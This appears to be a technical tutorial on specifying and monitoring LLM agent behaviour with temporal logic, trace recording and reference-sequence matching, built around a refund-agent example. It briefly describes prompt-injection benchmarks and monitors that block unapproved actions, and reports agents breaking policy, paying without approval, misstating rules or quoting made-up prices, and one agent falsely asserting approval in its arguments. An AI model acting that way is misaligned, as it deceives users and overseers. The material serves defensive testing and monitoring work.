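# Specifying and Validating Autonomous Agent Behaviour with Temporal Expressions

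## Agents, traces and why correct runs differ

A temporal expression is a rule about the order of events, for example that one event must come before another, may happen only once, or must eventually follow. Developers of autonomous agents use these rules to define which sequences of actions are correct, and a program checks each run against them. This is useful because an agent can do the same task correctly in several ways, and a test that accepts only one recorded sequence will fail other correct runs.

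An agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses actions to carry out a task. Most of those actions are tool calls, which are requests to run a named function with given arguments, such as `refund(order=8841, amount=40)`. The program runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then makes another call or writes its final message. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, represents one run as a sequence of calls τ = (c₁, c₂, …, cₖ) followed by the final message, where each call cᵢ pairs a tool name with its arguments. A trace, the ordered list of events from one run, can also include other events, such as tool results and handovers from one agent to another.

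### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refunds with five tools. `verify` checks the customer's identity, `lookup` fetches the order, `confirm` asks the customer whether to go ahead, `refund` pays the money and `email` sends the closing message. Here are eight of its runs, four correct and four faulty.

| Run | Calls, in order | Status |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | verify, lookup, confirm, refund, email | Correct |
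| R2 | lookup, verify, confirm, refund, email | Correct |
| R3 | verify, lookup, lookup, confirm, refund, email | Correct |
| R4 | verify, lookup, confirm, email | Correct: the customer declines |
| R5 | lookup, confirm, refund, email | Faulty: no identity check |
| R6 | verify, lookup, confirm, refund, refund, email | Faulty: the agent pays twice |
| R7 | verify, lookup, confirm, refund, email | Faulty: the customer answered no |
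| R8 | email | Faulty: the agent never attempts the task |

The labels in the last column come from the shop's policy, which no trace contains. R2 is correct because this shop lets the agent read an order before identifying the customer, which a pharmacy might not allow. R3 is correct because a second lookup changes nothing. R7 has the same calls as R1 in the same order, but it is faulty because the agent paid even though `confirm` returned the customer's refusal.

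### Why two correct runs differ

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. For each position, it computes a probability for every candidate token, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so the same input should give the same output.

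In practice it often does not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which one Qwen model, at temperature 0, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The cause was the load on the server. A server handles simultaneous requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because the arithmetic has limited precision, changing the order changes the rounding. With routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower, and in a separate test a comparable job took 42 seconds instead of 26.

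A small difference in an agent's wording can change what it does, because each token becomes part of the input for later tokens, and some of those tokens are tool calls. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) examines this process in 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, on a task from the web framework Django, the model's reasoning was the same for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded. For one of the agents, the median point of divergence was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0, so the lower temperature delayed divergence but did not prevent it.

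The agent's environment also varies. A tool may time out, a database may gain a record overnight, or a customer may word a reply differently, and each change gives the model different text to act on. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that such variation is enough to make runs differ even when the choice of tokens is fully deterministic. R3 could easily arise this way, if the first lookup timed out and the second worked.

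Yagubyan removed that source of variation by giving six models ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. He ran each model ten times on each of 19 office tasks at temperature 1.0, producing 1,140 traces. Ten runs of a task still produced between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct sequences of tool names on average, depending on the model. This is partly because some tasks can be done correctly in several ways. For the request "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", his scoring accepts multiple strategies as long as the agent consults the calendar. Vague requests like this one averaged 2.4 distinct sequences per ten runs, compared with 1.6 for scheduling tasks with a clear procedure. In the refund example, neither `verify` nor `lookup` needs the other's result, so the agent can follow either R1 or R2.

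Greater variation between runs can also go with more failures. In the same experiment, the combinations of model and task with the most uniform tool sequences reached 90.2% correctness, while the others reached only 61.2%. An unusual sequence may therefore be some evidence of a problem. But the comparison is between groups of runs, so it doesn't establish that the unusual runs within a group are the ones that failed. The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also well behind those of late 2026, so the exact rates may have changed.

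### Why the final answer is not enough

Checking only the outcome of a run can miss errors in the steps that led to it. The final message is unreliable to check, since Yagubyan found that final messages matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons, even when the tool sequences were identical. The state of the database is a more reliable check, but R5 and R1 refund the same order, leave the same email in the customer's inbox and leave the shop's database in the same state, so the missing identity check shows only in the trace.

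Such faults can appear even when no code that a developer would think to test has changed. Red Hat's *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that, after an update, runs a web search every time a user writes "Hello". All the unit tests still pass because they replace the model, which chooses the tools, with canned replies. Red Hat's remedy is to list queries with the tools the agent should call for each. For "Hello", it should call none.

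It is harder to say how common such hidden faults are, but *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) offers an estimate. The study used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline under a written policy. The benchmark scores mainly whether the agent completed the task. GPT-5 read the full transcripts of runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 and judged them on six further criteria, such as whether the agent's actions obeyed the policy and whether it did what it claimed. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs broke at least one criterion, depending on the model and the domain. In the shop, GPT-5's success rate fell from 0.79 to 0.58 when these runs were no longer counted as successes. Mistral's fell from 0.68 to 0.16, which put it behind Kimi, although it had scored higher than Kimi on the original measure.

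The researchers then read all 131 successes that the judge had flagged in the airline domain and agreed with it on about 94 to 95% of them. That supports the flags but doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. The headline range is higher than a check on tool calls alone could find, because several of the criteria concern what the agent told the customer, such as a misstated rule or a made-up price. In the airline runs, actions against policy, which would include a skipped identity check but not a false statement about baggage fees, accounted for 24 to 35% of the violations, depending on the model.

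### Stating what is correct

Developers have three main ways to specify which traces they accept. They can keep a reference run, which is a recorded or written sequence, and have a program compare every new run with it. They can write temporal rules by hand, each of which a trace either satisfies or violates. Or they can have a program build a behaviour model from runs that passed, showing which steps may follow which, and check whether new runs fit it.

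The standard notation for hand-written rules is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) to reason formally about how a program behaves over time. When LTL is applied to an agent, its smallest parts are predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on a single event, such as "this is a refund". Connectives join the predicates (¬ for not, ∧ for and, ∨ for or, → for if-then), and temporal operators relate them to other moments in the sequence. The examples below use a short trace from an agent that answers a question about a delivery date: lookup, lookup, email.

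| Operator | Written | True at an event when | Example in the trace lookup, lookup, email |
|---|---|---|---|
| next | X p | p holds at the following event | X lookup is true at the first event and false at the second |
| always | G p | p holds at this event and at every later one | G ¬refund is true at the first event |
| eventually | F p | p holds at this event or at some later one | F email is true at the first event |
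| until | p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every event from now up to that point | lookup U email is true at the first event |
| once in the past | O p | p holds at this event or at some earlier one | O lookup is true at the third event |

A formula holds for a whole trace if it is true at the first event. Each temporal operator is defined by what must be true at positions in the trace. For example, p U q ("p until q") is true at position i if there is a position j ≥ i where q is true, and p is true at every position k with i ≤ k < j. F and G can be defined using until, since F p is the same as true U p, and G p is the same as ¬F ¬p, which means that p never fails.

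Basic LTL only looks forward. People who write monitoring rules often add the backward-looking operator because it suits questions of permission. `G(refund → O verify)` means "whenever there is a refund, there has been an identity check". With forward operators only, the same rule becomes `(¬refund U verify) ∨ G ¬refund`. The second half is easy to forget, but it is needed because until requires its right-hand side to occur. Without it, the formula would reject a run with no refund and no identity check, even though that run obeys the rule.

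### Safety and liveness

Some rules are safety properties, which means that any violation can be detected after finitely many events, and no later event can repair it. One example is "no refund without an earlier identity check". If a trace begins with a lookup and then a refund, the agent has broken the rule whatever it does next.

A liveness property is a rule that something must eventually happen. Formally, every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies the rule, so an unfinished run can't violate it. For example, `F email` requires the agent to eventually send an email, and an agent that hasn't sent one yet may still do so.

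Many useful rules are neither purely safety nor purely liveness properties. "The agent pays exactly once" combines "at most once", which is safety, with "at least once", which is liveness. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider showed in the 1980s that every property of sequences can be split into a safety part and a liveness part in this way. The split is useful for monitoring an agent because a program can detect a breach of the safety part during the run, but must wait until the run ends to find that the liveness part is unmet. Pnueli's logic defines its formulas over infinite sequences, which have no end. That suits an operating system that never stops, but a refund agent does stop, so LTLf, the variant of the logic for finite traces, fits it better.

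### From programs to chips to agents

Computer scientists first used LTL for proofs and for model checking, in which a program searches every possible execution of a formal model for one that breaks the rule. Chip designers later used it to check simulations of their designs before manufacture. Assertions run alongside the simulation and compare its sequence of states with the sequence the engineers intended. Languages developed for this purpose include the Property Specification Language (PSL), SystemVerilog Assertions and the temporal expressions of the verification language *e*. They draw on LTL and add shorthand for the patterns engineers need most. Sheffler (2025) notes in *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* that without these languages, a verification team would have to code its own counters and state machines for each property, and such code is fragile and error-prone.

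Checking temporal logic in simulation covers only the executions that someone runs, so it lacks the completeness of model checking. But it needs no formal model of the system, and nobody has a complete one for an agent whose next step comes from a large language model. In a chip, "next" can mean the next clock tick. An agent has no such clock, so Sheffler's temporal expression language for agents can treat each tool call as a tick.

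## Recording a trace that can be checked

A program can only check a rule against what the trace contains. For example, if the trace records only tool names, no rule can distinguish R1 from R7, which differ only in what `confirm` returned. Developers must therefore decide which events to capture, what to extract from each and what counts as a step.

### Capture points

Many agent frameworks let developers attach their own code, called a hook, at fixed points in a run. In *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems*, Sheffler uses two hooks in Google's Agent Development Kit, one just before each tool call and one just after. The hooks also run at handovers, because an agent in this kit passes control to another by calling a tool, `transfer_to_agent`, with the other agent's name as an argument.

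An agent that spans several systems needs more capture points. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents software that collects events from three sources: LangGraph, a framework that runs an agent as a graph of steps; the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to external tools; and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents. An adapter for each source wraps the relevant operations and writes every event in a common format with an identifier, source, event type, timestamp and data.

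The trace contains no events for operations outside the wrappers. The LangGraph adapter, for example, misses a model call that the developer's code sends directly over HTTP. The A2A adapter records messages to a remote agent and the status updates that come back, but not what the remote agent does internally.

Ferrando also distinguishes observation events, which report an operation without delaying it, from decision events, which hold the operation until the monitors have responded. Either kind is enough to check a finished run, but only a decision event lets a monitor block the operation.

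### From events to predicates

The next step is to turn each event into predicates. Sheffler's example has three agents, which handle weather, greetings and farewells. It uses six predicates, one for a handover to each agent and one for a call to each agent's tool. For the refund agent, `refund` could be true when the agent calls the refund tool, and `declined` could be true when `confirm` returns a refusal. Evaluating `declined` requires the tool's result as well as its name.

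A predicate should rest on evidence that the model can't write itself. In one of Ferrando's tests, the agent writes in a call's arguments that it has approval. This has no effect, because the approval predicate becomes true only when the approval tool completes successfully. Trusted code can still be wrong. In another of the tests, the application labels a report as free of secrets when it contains one. A monitor that receives only the label accepts the report, but a second monitor that reads the report itself rejects it. If a predicate depends on the meaning of free text, developers may also use a language model to label the events.

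A team with five tools can write its predicates by hand, but applying the same rules to many agents requires sorting unfamiliar tools into general classes, such as payments and deletions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) does this for recorded runs from public benchmarks, using five classes of risky action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing a device or setting. A tool belongs to a class if its name contains one of the keywords for that class, such as `purge` for deletions or `transfer` for payments. A separate list, with words such as `confirm` and `approve`, identifies approvals.

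To measure the accuracy of this method, the researchers labelled 54 tool names by hand without looking at the detection results. The keywords assigned 30 risky classes to these tools, and 27 were correct, a precision of 0.90. The hand labels contained 32 risky classes, so recall was 0.84. The keywords did worst on tools that send data out, where they missed two of six.

A single bad keyword can cause more errors than these averages suggest. The approval list originally included `ack`, for "acknowledge", which also matched `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack`. The runs contained 595 calls to these two tools, and each one counted as an approval and suppressed every later alarm in its run. The researchers corrected this error, but the corrected list would still fail on the refund agent. It contains `verify`, so an identity check would count as approval of a payment. No keyword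 in any class matches `refund`, so the program would find no payments in the eight runs, and a rule that requires approval before every payment would accept them all.

Kekatos and colleagues also repeated their analysis with four different mappings from tools to classes. In AgentDojo, a benchmark where attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads, between 69.0% and 79.9% of successful attacks triggered at least one rule, as did between 26.0% and 43.9% of harmless runs. In STAC, a collection of attacks built from chains of calls that each look harmless, the detection rate ranged from 61.7% to 73.1%. Correcting the keywords with the hand labels produced the highest figure in each range, so more accurate classes led to more detections but also more false alarms. Differences this large make it hard to compare two monitors unless both use the same mapping.

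### What counts as a step

Operators such as "next" and "within six events" count steps, so the result of a check depends on what counts as a step. In Sheffler's language, the developer chooses a sampling event. Each time it occurs, the program evaluates the predicates and increases a counter by one. The weather example samples at the hook before a tool call, so each call is one step and its result doesn't add another.

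The rule `G(refund → X email)` requires an email directly after any refund. R1 satisfies this rule if each call is one step. If the recorder also adds a step for each result, the step after the refund call is the refund's result, so R1 violates the rule even though the agent did the same thing.

Removing events can have the opposite effect and hide a violation. Ferrando's main example is an agent that responds to computer incidents. Its clock advances when the agent requests an operation and again when the operation succeeds. Before the agent carries out a remediation, which is a repair that changes the system, it needs a recent approval and a recent checkpoint:

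`remediate → (O≤6 approval ∧ O≤3 checkpoint)`

Here O≤6 means "at this step or at most six steps earlier". Suppose the agent receives approval, runs one diagnostic, creates a checkpoint and then requests the remediation. The diagnostic and the checkpoint take two steps each and the request takes one, so the approval is five steps old and the rule permits the request. If the agent runs a second diagnostic before the checkpoint, the approval is seven steps old and the rule forbids the request. But if a developer drops diagnostic events to save storage, the approval is three steps old in both cases, and the monitor accepts the second request when it should reject it.

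Some rules can still be checked after events are filtered out of the trace. One of the STAC runs contains `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. Kekatos and colleagues keep only the approval and the deletion, which is safe because their rule requires an approval at any earlier point, however many events lie in between. A rule about real time needs timestamps. In a log they wrote to demonstrate this, consent expires after 24 hours, so the same export is allowed 12 hours after consent but is a violation after 48.

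### Attempts and effects

A tool call is only an attempt, since the tool may fail or a monitor may block the call. If `verify` is true whenever the agent calls the tool, then `G(refund → O verify)` accepts a run in which the identity check fails and the agent pays anyway. `verify` should therefore be true only when the check succeeds. But `refund` should be true when the agent attempts the refund, so that the monitor can stop the payment. Ferrando likewise counts approvals and checkpoints when they complete, and remediations and reports when the agent requests them.

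Rules about repetition also depend on this choice. If the first refund call returns an error because the payment service is down, and the second succeeds, a rule that allows one refund attempt rejects the run, while a rule that allows one completed refund accepts it. Timeouts are harder to classify, because the service may have paid the refund without its reply reaching the agent. The shop can't tell from the trace how many payments were made, and would need to check its payment records.

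If a monitor checks that the agent never makes an unapproved request, blocking such a request prevents its effect, but the attempt still happened, so the rule stays violated for the rest of the run. Software that blocks every request while a rule is violated will then also block later requests that have been approved. Ferrando instead uses a monitor that checks only whether the current request is permitted given the relevant history, and a separate audit record keeps the past violation. In his tests, an agent whose report was blocked for containing a secret could then send a harmless one. Resetting the monitor after each rejection would be unsafe in general, because it could also erase approvals and withdrawals of approval that still matter.

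### When a recording is sufficient

Ferrando gives a condition for when a recording holds enough information for a rule. Let H be the set of event histories that can occur in a particular deployment. For a history τ, let obs(τ) be the sequence that reaches the monitor after all selection, conversion and filtering, and let b(τ) be the correct answer to the question the rule poses, such as "may the agent pay now?". The recording is sufficient for that question if

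∀ τ, τ′ ∈ H: obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⟹ b(τ) = b(τ′)

In words, if two histories give the monitor the same input, they must require the same answer.

Ferrando proves that this condition holds exactly when some function b̂ can compute the correct answer from the monitor's input alone, so that b(τ) = b̂(obs(τ)) for every history τ in H. One direction is immediate, since a function gives equal outputs for equal inputs. For the other direction, we can define b̂(w) as the correct answer for any history that produces the input w. The choice of history doesn't matter because the condition guarantees that all histories with the same input have the same correct answer.

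R1 and R7 show how a recording can fail the condition. If the recording contains only tool names, the monitor receives verify, lookup, confirm, refund for both histories, but the payment is allowed in R1 and forbidden in R7. Adding the result of `confirm` removes the conflict. Whether a recording meets the condition also depends on the set H. If the shop's software removed the refund tool whenever a customer declined, R7 could not occur, and tool names would be enough for this question.

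The proof shows that a correct monitor exists but not how to build one. Ferrando's software doesn't test the condition, so a developer has to look for pairs of histories that break it. If such a pair exists, the monitor can reject every ambiguous request, but then it blocks R1 along with R7.

A small experiment shows both kinds of error. An agent handles several incidents and may report on one only after approval for that same incident. The approvals happen in LangGraph and the reports go out through MCP. Across seven scripted scenarios, the agent makes six unsafe reporting requests and two safe ones. When the trace includes events from both sources, each with its incident's identifier, the monitors block all six unsafe requests and allow both safe ones. When Ferrando removes the identifiers, approval for incident A looks the same as approval for incident B, and one unsafe report goes out.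 When he keeps the identifiers but records only the MCP events, the trace lacks the approvals, so the monitors block both safe reports.

### What existing benchmarks record

Published runs often lack the events needed to test such rules. Kekatos and colleagues audited AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, which is a collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
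| Runs or records | 6,899 | 483 | 571 |
| With an explicit approval | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| With an identifiable recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| With an identifiable object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| With real timestamps | None | None | None |

None of the three records the state before and after an action or whether the action can be reversed. Without approvals in the trace, a rule such as "no payment without earlier approval" flags every payment, just as a list of risky tools would. This limits what the detection rates from these benchmarks can show about temporal rules.

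The approvals are missing mainly because of how the benchmarks run their conversations. An approval answers a proposal, so the user needs a turn after the agent proposes something. Every AgentDojo run has only one user message, which states the task at the start, so even a better extraction method could not find approvals there. STAC averages 2.61 user turns per run, and a strict search of the users' messages finds permission in 39 runs instead of 6, but the permission comes before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 runs.

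τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Cao and colleagues used, has a different design. Its policy tells the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything, and a run has 7.08 user turns on average. Among 1,980 recorded runs, 1,039, or 52.5%, contain explicit permission from the user before the call that makes a change. None of the benchmark's 26 tools is an approval tool, so all of these approvals are in the conversation, and a recorder that captures only tool calls would miss them. As 88.7% of the runs contain a call that makes a change, about 59% of those runs have a visible approval. The search relies on particular wording, so it doesn't reveal how many of the others lacked permission and how many expressed it differently.

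### The missing fields

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event have twelve fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does, already provides some of them. It represents each operation as a span, a timed record with named attributes, and has a set of attributes for generative AI. The table compares the twelve fields with the attributes listed in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* and gives example values from a refund.

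| Proposed field | Possible value | In OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | 14:02:07 | Start and end time of the span |
| `actor` | Refund agent | Agent name and ID |
| `tool` | `refund` | Tool name |
| `action` | Payment | No class of action |
| `object` | Order 8841 | Only within the tool's arguments |
| `recipient` | The customer's card | Only within the tool's arguments |
| `source` | The shop's order database | Only an ID for data sources |
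| `approval_id` | The customer's yes to this refund | None |
| `session_id` | This conversation | Conversation ID |
| `state_before` | Order paid | None |
| `state_after` | Order refunded | None |
| `trust_domain` | The shop's own systems | None |

OpenTelemetry therefore supplies the timestamps and session identifiers that the three benchmarks lack, but not the approvals, states or trust domains. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* similarly argues that the attributes identify which version of an agent ran, but not who authorised it to act or under what constraints.

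Even the available attributes may be empty. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an earlier version of the standard, makes tool arguments and results optional and leaves them off by default because they may contain sensitive information. With the default settings, the recorded tool calls of R1 and R7 would be indistinguishable. The same version requires an error type when a tool fails, which helps to separate failed attempts from completed ones. When the GitHub user slovingu8688-beep proposed a standard event for actions that the software considered and deliberately did not carry out, OpenTelemetry had none.

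Developers can add the missing fields as custom attributes, although other tools won't recognise them automatically. Adding `approval_id` is also of little use if the user never gets a turn to approve anything. The standard names are also still changing. Greptime (2026) lists changes to the generative AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, such as replacing `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry later moved these conventions to a separate repository but had not yet published a release there. A predicate that reads an attribute by name can stop matching when the name changes, so developers need to test their predicates whenever they update the recording software.

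## Comparing a run with a reference sequence

Comparing new runs with a reference run requires no logic, and several agent-testing tools have it built in. For the refund agent, the natural reference is R1: verify, lookup, confirm, refund, email.

### Four kinds of comparison

Let the reference be r = (r₁, …, rₘ) and the run be s = (s₁, …, sₙ), where each item is a tool name.

Exact matching accepts the run if it has the same length as the reference and sᵢ = rᵢ at every position i.

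In-order matching accepts the run if all the reference's calls appear in it in the same order, with any number of extra calls before, between or after them. A program can check this in one pass by looking for r₁, then for r₂ in the rest of the run, and so on. In R2 it finds `verify` at the second call, but no `lookup` comes after that, so it rejects the run.

Any-order matching accepts the run if it contains each tool at least as often as the reference does, whatever the order.

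A graded score measures how close the two sequences are. One common score uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest sequence that remains in both after deleting calls without reordering the rest. For R1 and R2 its length is 4, for example verify, confirm, refund, email. To calculate it, let C(i, j) be the length for the first i calls of the reference and the first j calls of the run:

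C(i, j) = C(i−1, j−1) + 1 if rᵢ = sⱼ, and otherwise the larger of C(i−1, j) and C(i, j−1)

C is 0 when i or j is 0, and C(m, n) is the answer. Precision is LCS / n, the share of the run that fits the reference, and recall is LCS / m, the share of the reference that the run covers. Their harmonic mean is F1 = 2 · LCS / (m + n).

Another option is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other.

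### Verdicts on the eight runs

The table applies these definitions to the refund agent, with R1 as the reference. Its figures are calculated from tool names, not taken from a published experiment.

| Run | Status | Exact | In order | Any order | LCS F1 | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Correct | Accept | Accept | Accept | 1.00 | 0 |
| R2 | Correct | Reject | Reject | Accept | 0.80 | 2 |
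| R3 | Correct | Reject | Accept | Accept | 0.91 | 1 |
| R4 | Correct | Reject | Reject | Reject | 0.89 | 1 |
| R5 | Faulty | Reject | Reject | Reject | 0.89 | 1 |
| R6 | Faulty | Reject | Accept | Accept | 0.91 | 1 |
| R7 | Faulty | Accept | Accept | Accept | 1.00 | 0 |
| R8 | Faulty | Reject | Reject | Reject | 0.33 | 4 |

Exact matching raises three false alarms (R2, R3 and R4) and misses one faulty run (R7). In-order matching tolerates extra calls, which removes the false alarm on R3 but also makes it miss R6, in which the agent pays twice. Any-order matching also accepts R2, which leaves one false alarm (R4) and two misses (R6 and R7).

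R7 passes every time because its sequence of tool names is identical to R1's. Comparing arguments too wouldn't help if the agent refunds the same amount on the same order. A tester who scripts the customer can avoid this by giving each scenario its own reference. When the scripted customer says no, the right reference is R4, and exact matching then accepts R4 and rejects R7. In-order and any-order matching still accept R7 because they allow extra calls, including the payment.

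### Why the graded score ranks runs badly

No F1 threshold separates the correct runs from the faulty ones. A threshold low enough to accept R2, a correct run that scores 0.80, also accepts the faulty runs R5, R6 and R7. Raising the threshold enough to reject R5, which scores 0.89, also rejects the correct runs R2 and R4.

The reason becomes clear if we rewrite the formula. Let d be the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn the run into the reference, without substitutions. Then d = m + n − 2 · LCS, and therefore

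F1 = 1 − d / (m + n)

Skipping the identity check counts as one edit, while moving it after the lookup counts as two, a deletion and an insertion. A harmless change of order therefore lowers the score more than a missing security step does. R3 and R6 also get the same score, because a second lookup and a second payment each add one call and the formula doesn't weight steps by importance. A single omission has even less effect in longer runs, and a run that omits one call from a reference of 50 still scores 0.99.

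Other graded scores can be even more lenient. One measure in *Agent WARPP* (2025), which studies how well agents follow workflows, is the share of the reference's tool calls found in the longest common subsequence. This measures only recall, so extra calls don't lower the score and R6 would get 1.00.

A graded score can still be useful for comparing models. *GISAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on mapping and geographic analysis. Across models, the share of required operations an agent performed correlated almost perfectly with the share of tasks it solved (r = 0.99). But the agents performed 68 to 83% of the required operations while solving only 12 to 33% of the tasks, so a high score on one run is weak evidence that the run succeeded. The benchmark therefore uses the score only as a diagnostic.

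### How current tools implement matching

Pydantic Evals, a Python testing library, has the modes `exact`, `in_order` and `any_order`. Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators* explains that the default mode, `in_order`, returns the LCS F1 above rather than a verdict. The `any_order` mode returns an F1 score based on the calls the two sequences share, regardless of order. All three modes compare only tool names, and a separate evaluator checks arguments.

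Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) uses the same three names, but its default is `EXACT`, which also compares arguments. According to ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, every mode scores each invocation (roughly one user turn) as either 1.0 or 0.0 and averages the scores. If one of five invocations skips a required call, the conversation scores 0.8 and passes a threshold of 0.8. A developer who wants every invocation to match must set the threshold to 1.0.

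LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* describes four modes in the `agentevals` package. `strict` requires the same calls in the same order, and `unordered` requires the same calls in any order. `superset` allows extra calls, while `subset` allows omissions but no calls outside the reference. None of the four is in-order matching with extras. With R1 as the reference, `subset` accepts R5 and R8, because every call they make also appears in R1. Future AGI's *Trajectory Match* uses the names `subset` and `superset` the other way round, so moving a test between these tools without changing the setting reverses what it checks.

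Even modes that all ignore order can disagree. The following results, again a calculation from the documented definitions, assume that the arguments match.

| Run | ADK `ANY_ORDER` | Pydantic `any_order` | LangChain `unordered` | Future AGI `unordered` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2, correct | 1.0 | 1.00 | Accept | 1.00 |
| R3, correct | 1.0 | 0.91 | Reject | 1.00 |
| R5, faulty | 0.0 | 0.89 | Reject | 0.80 |
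| R6, faulty | 1.0 | 0.91 | Reject | 1.00 |

Future AGI treats each sequence as a set of tools and divides the number of tools the two sets share by the number of distinct tools across both. Because a set contains each tool only once, the double payment in R6 does not affect the score.

Arguments can also cause false alarms. By default, `agentevals` treats two calls as equal only if all their arguments are identical. If `email` takes the message text as an argument, a correct run fails whenever the model words the message differently. PyPI's *AgentEvals* documents several ways to relax this rule for a particular tool, such as comparing only certain fields or supplying a custom function. In its example, the function ignores capitalization, so "San Francisco" equals "san francisco".

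Pydantic leaves failed calls out of the comparison unless the developer asks for them. If the first lookup in R3 timed out, `exact` mode compares the remaining five calls with R1 and correctly accepts the run. But if the first refund in R6 timed out after paying the customer, the same default removes that call, and R6 matches R1 exactly.

### Several accepted references

The usual way to reduce false alarms is to accept more than one reference. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, lets developers list several valid reference sequences and scores each run against the one that fits it best. Its documentation calls this measure optimistic because the reference used depends on the run being scored.

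With R1, R2 and R4 as references, exact matching accepts all the correct runs except R3. Adding R3 to the list would allow one repeated lookup in one position, but not a third lookup or a repeated one before the identity check. If the shop allows up to three lookups before `confirm`, they can be arranged with one identity check in 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 ways. Since each arrangement can end with or without a refund, the developer needs 18 references for a task with five tools.

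The number of sequences grows much faster when more steps are independent. If k different steps can occur in any order, there are k! sequences, which is 120 for five steps and 3,628,800 for ten. The agents in *GISAgentBench* made between 13.6 and 28.5 tool calls per task on average, depending on the model. They could also choose between interchangeable operations, which further multiplies the number of sequences.

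Combining several references with in-order matching shortens the list but can let new kinds of faulty runs pass. Suppose the developer adds R4 so that the agent may finish without paying. The run verify, refund, lookup, confirm, email now passes, because it contains all of R4's calls in order and the refund counts as an extra call. In this run the agent pays before asking the customer, and the run would have failed with only R1 and R2 as references.

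A more compact alternative is to mark which steps are independent. *AuditKIT* can represent a reference as groups of calls, such as [verify, lookup], [confirm], [refund], [email]. However, grouping calls means that the agent should make them in a single response. If it makes them one after another, its score for parallel calls falls even though the result may be just as good. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) instead extracts the essential states from several passing runs and matches new runs against those states in order.

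### How often matching rejects correct runs

Direct measurements for tool-calling agents are scarce. *Validating agentic behavior when “correct” isn’t deterministic* (Mittal and Sharma, 2026) describes a hypothetical build that passes on Tuesday and fails on Wednesday with no change to the code. Network lag keeps a loading screen open for a few extra seconds. The agent waits and finishes the task, but its path no longer matches the recording. The example doesn't show how often such failures occur.

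For agents that operate graphical interfaces, *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) reports that human evaluators often score runs higher than reference matching does. It attributes this to datasets that usually contain only one path per task. This is the closest evidence for the sequence methods above, but it shows only the direction of the error, not its size.

Benchmark audits report error rates, but for other kinds of checks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) audited four tool-calling benchmarks that rely mostly on database checks and language-model judges. Three experts reviewed runs on 496 tasks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%). On the retail part of τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, they found 8 false alarms and 3 misses among 112 tasks. In one false alarm, the agent made all five expected calls but was marked as failing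 only because its reply didn't contain the number 1628, which was the wrong answer. The paper lists "trajectory lock-in" among the causes of error but gives no count of cases.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) found a similar problem in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Two annotators reviewed runs that the test scripts had marked as failures. One judged 37 of them correct and the other 35, and they agreed on 34. Some agents had used shell commands instead of the graphical interface. The main causes of the scripts' errors included ambiguous instructions and multiple valid paths, so not all of the errors came from fixing the path in advance.

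Dropping checks on the steps also has a drawback, because it can overstate success. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, grading only the reply overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points for four systems, compared with also checking their actions and the final state. That estimate assumes the additional checks are correct, since rejecting valid runs would inflate the gap.

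### Where a reference works well

Reference matching suits procedures with only one acceptable order. It also suits regression tests, where the developer wants to know whether an update changed the agent's behaviour. In such a test, rejecting R2 is useful even though R2 is correct, because comparing it with R1 shows which two calls changed places. Exact matching is also appropriate in a replay test, which feeds the agent recorded model replies and tool results. The model can't introduce variation there, so a different sequence points to a change in the surrounding code.

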